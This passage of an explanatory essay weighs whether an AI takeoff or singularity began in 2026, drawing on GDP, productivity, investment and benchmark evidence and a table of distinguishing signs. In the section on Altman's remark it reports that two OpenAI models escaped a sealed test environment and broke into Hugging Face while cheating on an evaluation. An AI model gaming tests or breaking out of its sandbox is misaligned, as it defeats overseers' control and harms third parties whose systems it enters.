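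The effect on output has been much smaller. In November, Jason Furman, a Harvard economist and former White House adviser, used the Federal Reserve's main model of the economy to estimate that building data centres had raised US GDP by about 0.3% (*The AI Boom's Two Engines*, 2026). By the third quarter of 2026, spending on data centres and their equipment had risen to 1.3% of GDP above its earlier trend, but about three quarters of it went on imports. When a company spends $100 million on foreign chips, investment and imports both rise by that amount. Statisticians subtract imports when they calculate GDP, so the purchase itself adds nothing. The construction and the stock market boom that came with it together raised GDP by about 0.6%.

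Furman's 0.3% measures the demand that construction created. It would be the same if nobody had switched the data centres on, because the simulation leaves out every productivity gain from AI and from the new equipment. The size of the figure therefore does not show how useful AI is or whether the economy has begun to improve itself.

Furman has separately estimated that using AI may have added about half a percentage point to productivity in total since 2019, according to *AI真的提高了生产力了吗？* (冯, 2026), a Chinese news article from July. He calculates that productivity has grown by an average of 2.1% a year since late 2019, and he expects it to grow by around 2.5% a year, not the 10% that some people in Silicon Valley hope for. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026) puts growth at 2.4% for the year to the third quarter of 2026.

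Headlines about investment can make the AI boom look like a takeoff. Fortune (2025) reported Furman's finding that spending on information-processing equipment and software was only 4% of GDP in the first half of 2025 but accounted for 92% of GDP growth. Furman did not conclude that the economy would have stopped growing without the boom, since interest rates and electricity prices would probably have been lower and other industries would have grown more.

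High investment is better evidence of what companies expect than of a takeoff. Wachter and Wachter, in *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition*, calculate that the spending makes sense if the companies expect a boom that raises productivity in the AI sector about 2.7-fold. The companies could be wrong. A macro-level takeoff requires the investment to raise output enough to pay for still more investment.

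Interest rates are ambiguous for a similar reason. People who expect to be much richer soon have less reason to save, so rates should rise before explosive growth begins. Stanford counted interest rates as mild evidence in July 2026. But in Furman's model, data-centre construction also raises rates by adding demand to an economy near full employment.

### How the signs can mislead

Slow adoption can hide a powerful technology. *Monitoring AI Adoption in the U.S. Economy* (Allen, 2026) reports that about 18% of American firms had adopted AI by the end of 2025. *AI, Productivity, and Work* (Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues, 2026) surveyed executives and found that AI use was wide but shallow, and that measured gains were smaller than the executives believed. Some firms become less productive at first, because staff spend time learning to use AI before it helps them. Economists call this dip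 and later rise a J-curve. Furman thinks perhaps 10% of firms have worked out how to get large gains.

Productivity can also rise for reasons unrelated to AI. Carollo and colleagues think the recent pickup mostly reflects causes that came before generative AI. CSIS's *America’s Unproven Productivity Boom, and the Cost of Misreading the Data* suggests that one such cause was firms letting go of surplus workers they had kept in 2020 and 2021, which raises output per worker without any new technology. Others think AI is already raising productivity. Ma (2026) quotes the economist Stephen Brown, who points out that output in information and communications rose in late 2025 while employment there fell. This fits both explanations, because an industry cutting surplus workers would show the same pattern.

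Comparing industries is more informative. If AI were the cause, productivity should grow faster in the industries that can use it most. Soto and colleagues find somewhat faster growth there, but the pattern has been fairly stable over time. Cakir Melek and Miller (2026), in *A New U.S. Productivity Chapter?*, find that industries with more AI adoption have faster productivity growth, but that adoption explains little of the overall change. The evidence so far suggests that AI has had a small effect on national productivity.

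National accounts may miss part of the effect. Statisticians often infer the output of a service from its revenue. If AI lets an accountant do the same work for half the price, revenue falls by half, and measured output may fall too unless the price index captures the change. Gains from AI can also be counted in the wrong place, such as under a factory that uses it. These errors could hide modest gains, but they probably couldn't hide growth of 20% a year, which would also require far more energy and equipment. Stanford's data show growth in energy use near its historical average and only a slight increase for electricity.

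At the micro level, the main problem is secrecy. A company that keeps its best model for its own research could have one well ahead of anything outsiders have tested. Even METR's assessment of Anthropic appeared with important evidence redacted. Companies also have reasons to exaggerate their progress, since investors reward rapid progress.

Saturated tests can make steady progress look like a slowdown. Suppose each new model makes half as many mistakes as the last. Successive scores might be 80%, 90%, 95% and 97.5%, so each gain is half as large as the one before, even though the error rate keeps halving. Once scores reach 100%, the test cannot detect further progress. Soto and colleagues note that this happened quickly with school and professional exams, and then with tests of expert reasoning. Harder tests solve the problem for a while, but comparing scores on the old and new tests does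 not show whether progress has sped up.

### Whether the singularity began in 2026

In a podcast interview released on 25 July 2026, Sam Altman said, "We are now, like, in the singularity." Days earlier, OpenAI had disclosed that two of its models had escaped a sealed test environment and broken into the AI platform Hugging Face while trying to cheat on an evaluation. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Sam Altman thinks the singularity is already here*, reports that Elon Musk agreed, and contrasts Altman's idea of the singularity with that of the futurist Ray Kurzweil, who expected an unmistakable break. Altman's 2025 essay "The Gentle Singularity" described a gradual change in which each new ability soon becomes routine. Fortune (2025) noted at the time that he was not yet claiming completely automated self-improvement.

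Altman's remark could therefore refer to either level. Read as a continuation of the essay, it is about the macro level, because it describes a society that AI is gradually transforming. Zahn (2026), in *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman claims AI singularity has arrived*, took it to mean that the technology can now improve itself, which could be true inside one laboratory.

Kai Riemer and Sandra Peter of the University of Sydney rejected the claim in the University of Sydney's *Are we in the AI 'singularity'?* (2026). They use a definition that they attribute to Vinge, in which machine intelligence exceeds human intelligence and improves itself so fast that people can no longer predict or control what happens. They argue that today's AI meets neither condition:

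1. A model's internal numbers, or weights, stay fixed while people use it. The models that broke into Hugging Face learned nothing from doing so. Making a better model takes a new training run, with data that people have selected and a large number of chips. AI helps with parts of this work, but people start each round.
2. People and machines are not climbing a single ladder of intelligence. AI far exceeds people at some tasks and fails at others that any child can do, so it makes no sense to say that one has surpassed the other.

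Their first argument applies to a single model, which is a smaller unit than the micro level requires. Fixed weights prevent a model from improving itself as it runs, but a laboratory can use that model to build a better one. Good's machine also made progress by designing a successor. The stronger part of their argument is that people still start and direct each round of improvement, so the loop isn't yet narrow in scope. Their definition is narrower than Vinge's, which allowed for a singularity through networks of computers and their users.

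The second argument is a good objection to claims that AI has become more intelligent than people in general. It matters less for self-improvement, which depends on how well AI can do AI research. Observers can measure that even if AI still fails at tasks a child finds easy.

The two sides disagree much less about the facts than about terminology. Riemer and Peter accept that AI generates training data and writes code for its own systems. Axios reported in August that the industry had not achieved full recursive self-improvement. If Altman means that a period of very rapid change has begun, Riemer and Peter's argument does not refute him, though such a loose claim is hard to test. If he means that AI can improve itself without people, the evidence is against him.

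The Hugging Face break-in doesn't settle the matter either. Brian Jackson of Info-Tech Research Group told Quiroz-Gutierrez that a singularity would require an AI that sets its own goals and sustains itself, whereas these models were pursuing a task people had assigned, and OpenAI could still shut them down. This is a third definition, based on independence, which an AI could gain without improving itself at all. A laboratory could also improve its AI explosively while keeping it under control.

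### Which signs would separate the levels

No single sign identifies the level of a takeoff, because each of them has other possible causes. The combinations are more informative.

| Sign | Micro takeoff without a macro one | Macro takeoff without a micro one |
|---|---|---|
| AI's share of research in the leading laboratory | Close to 100% if machines take off alone, lower if staff remain essential | Can stay well below 100% |
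| Progress with a fixed number of research chips | Each doubling comes sooner than the last | Slows or stays steady |
| The leader's advantage over its rivals | Widens, at least in models it has not released | Stays small, because improvements spread |
| Effect of losing new chips or outside ideas | Acceleration continues for some time | Acceleration stops |
| National output and productivity | Ordinary growth | Growth rises year after year in many industries |
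| Investment | Can stay level | Rises with output and pays for itself |
| Capital's share of income | Continues its old trend | Rises quickly, unless people remain essential |

The rows about fixed chips and lost supplies are the most informative. Two laboratories could double their pace of research, but if one did so by buying twice as many chips, its progress would depend on the wider economy. A company could test for this dependence by keeping the amount of computing it uses for research constant for six months and recording whether its algorithms improved faster in the last three months than in the first three.

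In December 2026, neither column describes the world well. Anthropic's faster progress, the growing share of research done by AI, and the ordinary national statistics all fit the first column. But Anthropic was also buying far more computing power, so its acceleration does not show that one laboratory can take off alone. The investment boom fits the second column only in part, because it has not yet produced the rising growth in output that would pay for it.
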